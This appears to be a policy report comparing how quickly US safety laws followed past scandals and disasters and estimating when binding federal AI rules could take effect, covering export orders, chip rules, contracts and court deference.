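A company caught behaving badly can speed up a bill that is already moving, as GM's investigation of Nader did. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee give an example from finance in their book *Billionaire Backlash*. According to Prospect's review of the book, *A right good scandal* (2026), Republicans were blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill in April 2010, well over a year after the crash that had prompted it. On 27 April Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about emails in which staff disparaged investments the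 bank was selling to its own clients. The filibuster collapsed almost overnight, and the bill became law within three months. Culpepper and Lee think that nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill, and that opposing it had become too damaging politically. But the 1958 law passed quickly even though no company was to blame for the collisions, and Boeing's deception of the FAA did not produce a fast law in 2020.

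The effect of a legislator with a committee is harder to test. Ribicoff, Magnuson and Kefauver all used their committees well, but nearly every bill that becomes law has a senior sponsor, so their presence behind these laws is weak evidence that they made a difference. Presidents may have mattered more, since Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson all asked for the laws they signed, though Roosevelt never made the 1938 act a priority.

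The remaining factor the fast cases might share is an industry that prefers one federal rule to many state ones. Carmakers accepted federal standards in 1966 partly for this reason. AI companies had the same preference in 2026, but Congress passed nothing. The self-driving car industry had it too, and its bills failed largely because of that preference.

### The self-driving car bills

Most of the cases were included because a law or rule eventually resulted, which weakens every comparison so far. If scandals, ready bills and powerful sponsors are just as common in cases where no law or rule resulted, they explain very little.

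In September 2017 the House unanimously passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have created a federal framework for highly automated cars. That autumn the Senate Commerce Committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act. Its lead sponsor was the committee's chairman, John Thune, who would later negotiate over AI as majority leader. The bill had support from both parties and the industry. Companies had a strong reason to seek a single rule because thirty states and the District of Columbia had passed their own laws on self-driving cars (Morning Consult, *Self-Driving Legislation Sputters in 2018, and 2019 Prospects Aren’t Much Better*, 2018).

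Several senators blocked the bill with holds, which signal that a senator will object to a quick vote. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018* reported that one of them, Republican Roger Wicker of Mississippi, was worried about state laws protecting car dealers. Most of the senators with holds were Democrats, who mainly objected that the bill would displace state safety rules indefinitely, even where no federal standard existed to replace them. The 1966 car safety act had avoided this problem.

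In March 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode, with a human driver on board, hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The death was sudden and widely reported, but it made the AV START Act less likely to pass. Reason reports that five Democratic senators kept the bill off the floor after the crash. The bill would have put more self-driving cars on the road, so the crash helped its opponents, whereas the elixir deaths had strengthened the case for Copeland's bill because it would restrict medicines.

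Late in 2018 the sponsors tried to attach AV START to a year-end spending bill. They needed the support of trial lawyers, whom Thune called a "big part of the equation" for winning Democrats. On a Monday the lawyers' association said it could accept new wording that protected the right to sue under state law and limited forced arbitration. By Friday it had read the rest of the draft and opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*. The Senate then passed its spending bill without AV START. "You can put a nail in that coffin," Thune said, according to *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now* (Dodge, 2018).

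The dispute has continued since that bill failed. In February 2026 a House panel advanced a new SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11, and the Michigan Democrat Debbie Dingell withdrew as a co-sponsor and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Preemption was again among the objections. The new bill would set safety standards and let manufacturers leave out steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

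Adam Thierer and Kevin Frazier, who both favour light regulation of new technology, think the senators' caution was deadly. They argue in R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* that getting self-driving cars onto more roads sooner would have saved many lives. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, though they accept that the bills would not have prevented all these deaths. They also say that states would have kept most of their power over road safety, because the bills covered only the design, construction and performance of the cars.

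The principle is sound, because people die when a safer technology is delayed, as the airbag dispute showed. But the figure of 278,000 is of very little use for estimating how many. Suppose the bills had put 100,000 extra robotaxis on the road, each driving 50,000 miles a year. At recent American death rates, human drivers covering the same distance would have been involved in about 60 deaths a year, so even perfect robotaxis could not have saved more than that. Larger fleets would have saved more, but in 2018 Waymo was only about to launch the first fully driverless taxi service. Companies could also launch services without the bills, as long as their cars met the existing federal standards. The technology was probably a bigger constraint than Congress in the first few years, though the lack of a federal law may have led to more deaths later, as the cars improved.

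### Privacy after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, the same month as the Uber crash, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress in April, in a televised confrontation much like GM's in 1966. California passed a privacy law that June, and technology companies began asking for a single federal one. Congress passed no law comparable to the car safety act, though almost everything that had helped that act was present.

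Preemption was again a major reason. Republicans generally wanted a federal law to replace state ones, while many Democrats wanted to keep California's protections and let individuals sue. In July 2022 a House committee approved a compromise 53 to 2, but the bill never reached the floor. California's leaders objected that it would override their law, and Senator Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. She made a similar objection to the AI proposals of 2026.

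The victims were also less visible. Many people disliked what had happened to their data, but few could show that it had hurt them. And the Federal Trade Commission could act under its existing powers. It fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, which may have made a new law seem less urgent.

The two parties were also angry with social media companies for different reasons. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* reports that in 2015 about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2018, 64 per cent of Republicans believed that social media platforms favoured liberal views. Democrats came to want more moderation of harmful posts, while Republicans came to want less. These disagreements were about content rather than privacy, but they made it harder to form a coalition against the companies.

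In Europe, Edward Snowden's leaks probably strengthened the General Data Protection Regulation, but they did not make it pass quickly. The European Commission proposed the regulation in January 2012, and by June 2013 lobbyists were pressing for thousands of amendments. Days later, the leaks revealed that American intelligence had been collecting data from large technology companies. Parliament approved the regulation in March 2014 with only ten votes against, and Prospect, following Culpepper and Lee, credits the leaks with rescuing it. But the EU did not adopt the final text until April 2016, 51 months after the proposal, which was over a year longer than the AI Act took.

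Culpepper and Lee theorise that whether a scandal changes policy depends on whether the issue is "hard" or "easy". On a hard issue, such as financial regulation in 2010, most voters know that they don't understand the details and are open to persuasion. On an easy issue they have already made up their minds. In 2015 reporters revealed that ExxonMobil's own scientists had modelled global warming since the late 1970s, while the company spent decades casting doubt on the science. The story had no visible effect on American climate policy. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 also divided people by party, with 31 per cent of Democrats but only 14 per cent of Republicans blaming a lack of regulation.

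The theory fits these cases, though an issue is easy to call "hard" after a law has passed. Prospect also notes that the most persuasive examples are at least ten years old, and doubts that a divided public can still agree on what a scandal means. AI still looked like a hard issue in late 2026 because members of both parties supported regulation and members of both opposed preemption.

### Counting disasters instead of laws

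A better test is to start with disasters and count how many led to a change in policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did this for 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazard events in 85 countries. Governments had scored their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how much each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They compared that change with the number of disasters in the first period and the deaths, economic losses and people affected, each relative to the country's long-run average.

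Disasters did not predict better policy. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, even after the researchers adjusted for income, starting scores and type of hazard. Countries with unusually many or severe disasters generally reported less progress. But individual countries varied widely. Chile and Japan are both rich and had suffered similarly severe disasters by their own standards, yet Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly moved.

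This is good evidence against the idea that a worse disaster automatically brings more reform, but it is only loosely related to product safety, because natural disasters seldom involve a manufacturer whose product a legislature can regulate. Governments also graded themselves, and officials who had just lived through a disaster may have graded more harshly. A score covering 22 activities could easily miss one important new law.

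Research on company scandals comes closer. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2017) compiled a history of accounting regulation and more than 2,000 episodes of accounting scandal in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. According to ECGI's *corporate scandals and regulation*, a summary of the study, an average year between 1970 and 2015 had 33.1 episodes of scandal and 14.7 of regulation, so more than half of the scandals had no regulation of their own. The researchers found that scandals tended to come before regulation over long periods, which supports the usual story. But regulation also tended to come before further scandals, perhaps because new rules define more conduct as scandalous, so timing alone can't prove that one caused the other.

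Birkland's comparison of four kinds of disaster helps explain the wide variation behind the averages. Earthquakes led to more work on prevention than hurricanes did, largely because seismologists and engineers had formed an organised group that kept making proposals between disasters. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland notes that professionals know much more than the public about the earthquake threat outside California. No comparable group worked on hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 drew enormous attention but hardened a conflict between two already entrenched sides.

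The oil spill case is the closest to the product safety cases. Congress had argued for over a decade about who should pay for spills and whether a federal law should override state ones. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. The act let states keep stricter liability rules.

### Necessary conditions and helpful ones

In most of the stalled cases, legislators agreed that there was a problem but not on who should have power over it, which suggests that fast legislation depends on settling that question. The self-driving car and privacy bills stalled over the states' powers, and the federal AI proposals stalled partly for the same reason. The armed forces' exemption held up the air collision bills. The fast laws settled such questions. The 1966 act preempted the states only where a federal standard was in effect and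 left people free to sue. In 1958, Eisenhower backed the transfer of power to a civilian air agency.

A settlement of this kind looks close to necessary for a fast American statute wherever several authorities already have a claim. This is partly circular, because a law passes when enough people agree to it, but it is still useful, since anyone can check before the vote whether a bill has resolved the question. A text prepared in advance is nearly as important, though Congress can do without one if it leaves the details to an agency, as it did with the TREAD Act. Victims, corporate misconduct and a president's support all seem to help, but each was missing from at least one law that passed. An industry's wish for a single rule can help or hurt, depending on what the industry demands in return.

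These conclusions rest on very few cases. All five fast laws followed physical harm, but even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with up to 45 per cent of fast laws not following physical harm. They are not a random sample, and they are not independent, since the 1962 law amended the 1938 one. Six conditions that may each be present or absent can combine in 64 ways, far more than the number of cases, so several different explanations will fit the table equally well. A proper test would list every serious product disaster in advance, including the ones that nobody remembers because no law followed.

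## How long the rules lasted and what they achieved

The five American laws that passed within nine months of a scandal or disaster all still have their main safety provisions in force. A safety law can also last in the sense that the agency keeps making rules under it, or that the existing rules keep affecting what companies build and sell.

A law can remain in force while producing few new rules. The 1966 car safety act stayed "facially intact", as Mashaw and Harfst put it, through the years when NHTSA issued hardly any important standards. The agency turned to other work, such as star ratings for new cars, voluntary agreements that no court can enforce, and recalls, which in some years covered more vehicles than Americans bought new. The early standards continued to affect what manufacturers did, because every new car still had to meet them.

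Congress can also keep a statute but remove important parts of it. Congress and the courts repealed or cut back several of the most consequential provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, some before they took effect (Scheffler, 2024). Scheffler blames this partly on trade-offs between passing a law and making it last. The 1966 act may have involved a similar trade-off. The right to challenge a standard in court before it applied probably made the act easier for carmakers to accept, and they then used that right against NHTSA's more ambitious rules. Boeing's exemption from the 2020 alerting requirement and the EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules also left the statutes in place but reduced or delayed their effect.

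### What happens to laws after they pass

The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied how long all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 survived, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of changing substantially or ending, including a 1 per cent chance of ending outright. At those rates, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would change substantially or end within a decade, and about a tenth would end outright. Programmes that survived for ten years were much less likely to change or end after that. Change was more common when control of Congress switched parties.

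Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead found a similar ten-year period of risk in a study of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. They also found that repeals were the least likely type of bill to pass over a 60-year period, as Ragusa explains in *Undoing Past Policies*. A repeal was most likely when a united party had just returned to power after a long time in the minority. Their model predicts that, for the Republicans who took Congress in 1995, a one standard deviation increase in party unity would roughly triple the chance of a repeal, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015). They found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because the laws work badly.

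Those Republicans also repealed the national speed limit, which had lasted more than twenty years. It is an exception to the ten-year pattern and shows that a safety law can remain vulnerable if it inconveniences people every day.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that Congress was more likely to amend a law if control of the government was split between the parties when it passed, or if the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Ragusa and Birkhead, however, found that support from both parties makes repeal less likely. These findings are compatible, because a compromise may leave both parties with something they want to revise but little reason to repeal the whole law.

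Amendments are a poor measure of failure because they can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, and Maltzman and Shipan count both kinds. By their measure, the 1938 drug act became less stable when Congress amended it in 1962, even though the amendments gave the FDA more power. The 1974 law on cars weakened regulation by banning the seat belt interlock, but it also strengthened recalls.

Eric Patashnik, who wrote *Reforms at Risk*, puts more weight on how a law affects different groups. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he said laws last longer when they create supporters with a stake in them, lead companies or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken or divide their opponents. A law is in danger if its benefits are spread thinly and its burdens fall heavily on a few organised groups. He doesn't think opinion polls taken when a law passes predict its survival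 very well, because people often form a view only after experiencing its effects.

By Patashnik's criteria, product safety rules start at a disadvantage, because carmakers know exactly what an airbag costs while the people it will save don't know in advance that they will need one. The airbag rule had one organised group of supporters, the insurers, who sued the Reagan administration when it rescinded the rule. The rule was easier to rescind in 1981 than it would have been ten years later, when manufacturers had invested in airbags and were using them to sell cars.

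According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, of Maltzman and Shipan's later research, people will not invest in complying with a law they expect to change soon. The summary gives this as a reason for doing the research, not as a finding, but it fits GM's decision to halve its planned production of airbag cars for 1974 after the rule was delayed. Uncertainty about a rule's future may therefore discourage the investment that would have protected it.

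### Why approval may outlast standards

Under premarket approval, a company can't sell its product until the regulator has decided, so delay costs it sales. This gives the company a reason to provide evidence promptly and to want the regulator to have enough staff. Under a system of standards, a company can keep selling its product until a new rule applies, so delay saves it money while the public bears the risk.

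This difference should matter most when an administration has little interest in regulating. Companies can carry on as before when a standards agency stops work, but they complain when an approval agency does, because their new products can't reach the market. The user fees of 1992 are good evidence of this, since drug companies agreed to pay for reviewers to examine their own products, while carmakers had no similar reason to pay NHTSA to finish a rule.

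The 1962 drug amendments are a better test because they applied the same effectiveness requirement to two groups of medicines. The requirement affected companies at once for new drugs, which had to meet it before going on sale, while older drugs could stay on sale during an FDA review that took more than twenty years. The comparison isn't perfect, because the agency had a large backlog and a small staff, but makers of older drugs whose effectiveness was in doubt gained from every extra year of review.

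Slow approvals also harm patients, as Peltzman and other critics of the FDA argued. Congress responded by speeding up reviews, but it kept the requirement to prove safety and effectiveness. The approval system survived decades of criticism that might have ended a safety standard. A durable system can still keep useful drugs from patients, so its survival doesn't show that the critics were wrong.

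Companies that lose money from delay may also try to weaken the requirements, as Boeing did with the alerting rule. Makers of dietary supplements avoided premarket approval for most of their products under a 1994 law. An approval system can also keep running while its checks become less independent, as happened when the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees. Approval therefore seems less vulnerable than standards to neglect, but not clearly less vulnerable to lobbying.

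### How many lives the car rules saved

NHTSA's largest estimate, from *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), is that car safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. Nearly half of the total came in the last ten years of that period, when more people wore seat belts and most cars on the road had modern equipment.

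The estimate rests on 82 evaluations that NHTSA had published since 1975. A typical evaluation compared vehicles built just before a model received a new device with those built just after, and estimated how much the device reduced deaths. Kahane then identified the devices in each vehicle in the federal records of fatal crashes and calculated how much greater the risk would have been without them. Suppose one device cuts the risk of death by 20 per cent and a second cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of what it was, so for every 72 people who died, 100 would have died without the devices.

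By 2012 the risk of occupant death in the average car or light truck on the road was 44 per cent of that in a vehicle with 1955 equipment. That year 21,696 occupants died. Dividing that number by 0.44 gives about 49,300 deaths without the safety technology added since 1955. That is 27,600 more than occurred, very close to Kahane's figure.

The death rate per mile fell further than vehicle improvements can explain. Kahane divided the overall rate by the vehicle risk to find the combined effect of everything else, including roads, medicine, drunk driving and the age of drivers. The table sets the level around 1960 at 100, and the overall figure for 1983 is the product of the figures for vehicle risk and everything else.

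| Year | Risk from the vehicle | Everything else | Occupant deaths per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1983 | 87 | 51 | 44 |
| 2012 | 44 | 43 | 19 |

Mashaw and Harfst cite NHTSA's research to argue that much of the fall in deaths would have happened anyway. The table supports them for the years before 1983, when vehicle risk fell by only 13 per cent and the risk from everything else by 49 per cent. The large generation born after the Second World War was growing out of its most dangerous driving years, new interstate highways were opening, and more women, who have fewer fatal crashes, were driving. After 1983, vehicle risk fell by 49 per cent and the risk from everything else by 16 per cent.

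Some of the later improvement in vehicle risk came from greater seat belt use rather than better cars. Kahane counts belt use as part of vehicle safety, and the only sudden drop in his vehicle index came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws led millions of people to fasten belts they already had. Belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, or 54 per cent, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Energy-absorbing steering assemblies, which were on the government's 1965 purchasing list, account for another 79,989.

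Kahane's total includes devices that manufacturers fitted before a standard required them and some that no standard ever required, so it estimates what the technology saved, and only part of that was due to the federal rules. Without the 1966 act, many cars would still have had the front lap belts that carmakers had already promised, but probably fewer would have had shoulder belts or safer steering columns. Nobody can say how many fewer, because there is no comparable country where American carmakers sold the same cars without the rules or the threat of them.

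### Whether drivers took more risks

Peltzman, the economist who criticised the 1962 drug law, argued that drivers who feel better protected take more risks, which makes crashes more frequent. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so some of the harm from those extra crashes falls on people outside the car. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking since regulation began.

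Peltzman used a method similar to the one in his study of medicines. He used the relationship between road deaths and factors such as income, drinking and speed to predict the death rate without the federal rules, then compared this with the actual rate. The rules he studied included those on seat belts, steering columns, windscreens, dual brakes and padded dashboards, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled that his research assistant "couldn't find any benefit" from the regulation. He concluded that more deaths among people outside the cars had cancelled out the benefit to those inside.

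Kahane's figures help explain why Peltzman might have missed a real benefit. In 1975 many cars on the road were older than the first standards, and the average vehicle's risk had fallen by less than 10 per cent since 1955. Peltzman was trying to detect that small effect while the population of drivers and the road network were changing rapidly. A modest error in his forecast could have hidden the whole benefit.

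But Kahane's method does not refute Peltzman either. It estimates how many people would have died in otherwise identical conditions, with the same drivers making the same journeys. If belts led people to drive faster, most of the extra crashes would be counted under "everything else" instead of reducing the estimate of lives saved.

Other researchers tested the idea directly and disagreed about the size of the effect:

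- Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which belts and the new designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths.
- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but much larger gains from the safety devices.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no extra risk-taking.
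- Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, found an important effect that reduced the benefit of regulation, but could not estimate it precisely.

Most tests have found that drivers took at least some extra risks, according to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, but most used totals for whole states or countries. Such totals cannot show whether the people who drove more dangerously were the ones with safer cars.

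Drivers may have offset some of the benefit by taking more risks, but a complete offset is hard to reconcile with what happened after 1983. Vehicle risk roughly halved, so the risk from everything else would have had to double to cancel the benefit for occupants alone, but it fell slightly. Less drunk driving and better medicine could have hidden some increase in risk-taking, but probably not a doubling. Pedestrian deaths were also lower in 2012 than in the mid-1970s, though people may have been walking less. The car rules very likely saved many lives, though fewer than Kahane's total.

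### Whether haste makes bad law

Critics often object that legislators design laws badly when they rush to pass them after a disaster, and there is some evidence for this. The quick ban on the interlock helped create the loophole for detachable automatic belts, and Congress, which allowed automatic approval of drugs in 1938, took 24 years to end it.

The usual reply is that the fast laws, except the TREAD Act, had been in preparation long before they passed. But not all major laws have texts prepared in advance. *Governments Are Instituted* (Lewis, 2025) reports that Jeremy Gelman traced the policy ideas in seven landmark laws back to the bills where they first appeared, and found that Congress had put the laws together in very different ways.

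More time doesn't guarantee a better design. The EU had years to prepare its high-risk AI rules and still had to postpone them. The new-drug section of 1938 was written in a hurry but, despite its faults, became the basis of a system still in use. Drafting early gives legislators time to find mistakes, but they may have written the draft to solve a different problem, as Kefauver did with his effectiveness requirement.

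## How soon further binding AI rules could apply

If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the December 2026 bills, and the president signs it on 1 July 2027, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once under the current draft. Most of the other duties would start 18 months after signing, on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before a new president takes office. At a similar point in January 2025, the incoming administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect, which created problems for the emergency braking rule for cars.

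Some duties could start on that date even if the Commerce Department were late. Congress could require incident reports from a fixed day, as it did with the pilot certificate requirement of 2010. But a duty to meet a government safety standard would have to wait until the department wrote the standard.

### Three timetables

The table keeps the signing date of 1 July 2027 and replaces the bill's 18 months with intervals from earlier cases. It assumes that no court blocks the rules and that neither Congress nor a later administration changes the dates.

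| Path | Law to final rule | Rule to compliance | Main duties apply | Major model releases after December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drafted | 18 months for both stages | | January 2029 | 4 |
| Fast | 144 days (first car standards) | 3 months (California's SB 53) | February 2028 | 2 |
| Middle | 2½ years (emergency braking) | 1 year (usual limit in the 1966 car safety act) | About January 2031 | 8 |
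| Slow | 6 years (rear cameras) | 4 years (rear cameras) | Mid-2037 | 21 |

On the fast path, Congress tells the department to adapt safety frameworks that companies already publish. On the middle path, the rules are more demanding than those frameworks, so the department has to collect evidence and answer objections. The slow path adds a long dispute about cost. Its four-year lead time is hard to imagine for AI, because developers don't have to retool factories. With a one-year lead time, the duties on the slow path would apply in mid-2034.

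The last column assumes that a developer releases a major model every six months. This figure is based on reporting about the Chinese developer Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to Nvidia chips abroad. Anthropic has moved faster at times, announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and releasing Mythos 5 by 12 June. At one release every two months, the numbers in the column would triple.

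The signing date is optimistic. It falls about ten months after attention surged in September 2026, so the law would pass slightly more slowly than the 1938 drug act but much faster than the 2010 pilot law. Meeting that date would also require the signature of a president who called the issue a "hoax", or enough votes to override a veto. The bill's sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text in late November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. If the new Congress took 17½ months, as long as the Senate's car safety work took from first hearing to signature, the law would pass in June 2028 and the SAFE AI Act's main duties would start in December 2029.

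Published predictions are little help in estimating when further binding rules could apply. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing from June, suggested that the president's voluntary review of new models could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. In September Senator John Kennedy predicted that Congress would pass no AI bill before the midterms and probably none in the session after them. He was right about the period before the midterms. Neither prediction gave a probability or covered 2027.

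### Orders to a single company

The US government has already restricted AI models without a new law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company withdrew both from all users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter used an "is informed" requirement, which lets the department confidentially tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States without permanent residence.

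The department had used such orders fairly regularly against sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. About two weeks after the Anthropic directive, it let a list of named organisations use Mythos again, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports.

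The legal basis is doubtful because a person who uses a model over the internet never receives the model. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and the department wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The department could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, since the rules don't treat giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out its source code. That comparison may understate the danger of distillation, because Anthropic itself has complained that foreign developers use it successfully. A customer filed a lawsuit on 23 June challenging the department's reading.

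An export order can quickly cut off foreign users, and it may lead a company to withdraw a model for everyone. But it cannot require the company to publish a safety framework or report accidents, and it is unclear whether it covers a model used only by American staff inside the company. A new statute could cover all of these, much as the FAA's emergency powers let it ground aircraft that Americans fly within the United States.

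The administration also relies on informal pressure. Its executive order of 2 June expressly does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Pillsbury. By August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) described the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the government had not published the framework it was using. A company may therefore already need permission in practice, but it cannot look up the requirements, and the public cannot check whether the government treats companies alike.

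### The November 2026 chip rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced an interim final rule on 15 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting the advanced chips they cannot buy. The rule took effect four days later, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of those companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing work among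 sites. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The announcement followed a scandal over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the rule as "long-awaited" and traces the loophole to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that cloud computing was not subject to export controls. The scandal may have sped up the rule, as disasters sped up bills that were already before Congress.

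Most safety regulators could not move this fast. Congress exempted export controls from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first. To skip this step, a new AI safety office would need a similar exemption or "good cause" for each interim rule. Export powers also cover only the movement and use of controlled technology. BIS can decide whose computing needs a licence, but it cannot use this rule to make an American developer test a model before selling it to Americans.

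Governments can also abandon interim rules quickly. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

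The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights. That category might have given the government a firmer basis for its order to Anthropic than the argument about foreign users did.

### Conditions on government contracts

Federal agencies can put safety conditions into their contracts without waiting for Congress. These conditions could require suppliers to report incidents or give government testers access to each new model. The federal purchasing agency took ten months to write its 1965 list of car safety requirements. At that pace, a similar effort begun in January 2027 would finish around November.

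These conditions would bind only companies that want the contracts, and only within the scope of each contract. A developer could decline to bid, or use a more dangerous model internally. The conditions could still have a wide effect if developers found it easier to use the same procedures for every customer. TechTarget points out that the voluntary review in the June order may not be voluntary in practice for companies seeking federal work.

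Purchasing decisions can also serve other purposes. In February 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which led some people to suspect that the export order in June was meant to target the company rather than address a danger. A published list that applied to every supplier would be less open to that suspicion.

### Making companies keep their promises

Congress could turn the companies' many existing commitments into temporary standards, as it did with the government's purchasing list in 1966. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* mentions commitments to the White House, government testing before release and the EU's code of practice for model providers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus, across state and foreign laws, that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks.

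The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 came close to this approach. It would have required large developers to follow the safety plans they published and let the Commerce Secretary set minimum quality standards by rule, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The requirement to follow published plans needs almost no rulemaking, because each company writes its own plan.

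A law that holds AI companies to their own promises can make breaking them punishable from its first day, but it can't make a company do more than it has promised. The most careless developer could therefore have the lightest duties until there are minimum standards. Those due in January 2027 under the White House accord might reduce the differences between developers' duties if they are specific enough for a court to apply.

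The Foundation for American Innovation argues against writing today's technical standards into statute because they would soon be outdated. This is a good reason to give interim standards an expiry date. The 1966 car safety act required new and revised standards within a year of the first ones.

### What could make AI slower than cars

Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are less settled than crash tests were. NHTSA took only eight months to fix its crash-test dummy after the Chrysler ruling, but with AI, people also disagree about what a test result means. The government restricted Anthropic's models over reported ways of bypassing their safety controls, but the company said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. To defend such a decision, a regulator would need an agreed way to measure how much harm a weakness makes possible.

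A binding rule would also need testers. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that there is no independent private market for checking AI safety yet, and that the government should do the checking at first. The lack of private testers could delay the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act more than the SAFE AI Act, which would use government evaluators.

Courts may also be stricter with AI regulators than they were with NHTSA's early successors. From 1984, under *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may conclude that its best reading leaves a choice to the agency.

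The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* examined 91 decisions from the first 14 months after that ruling. Courts agreed with the agency's reading of the law in 52 of them, or 57 per cent. The usual benchmark is *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, a 2017 study by the law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker. It found that appeals courts upheld 71 per cent of 1,558 agency readings between 2003 and 2013. The gap is probably too large to be chance, but the two studies cover different courts and kinds of case. A Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said that agencies' success rates had stayed fairly consistent.

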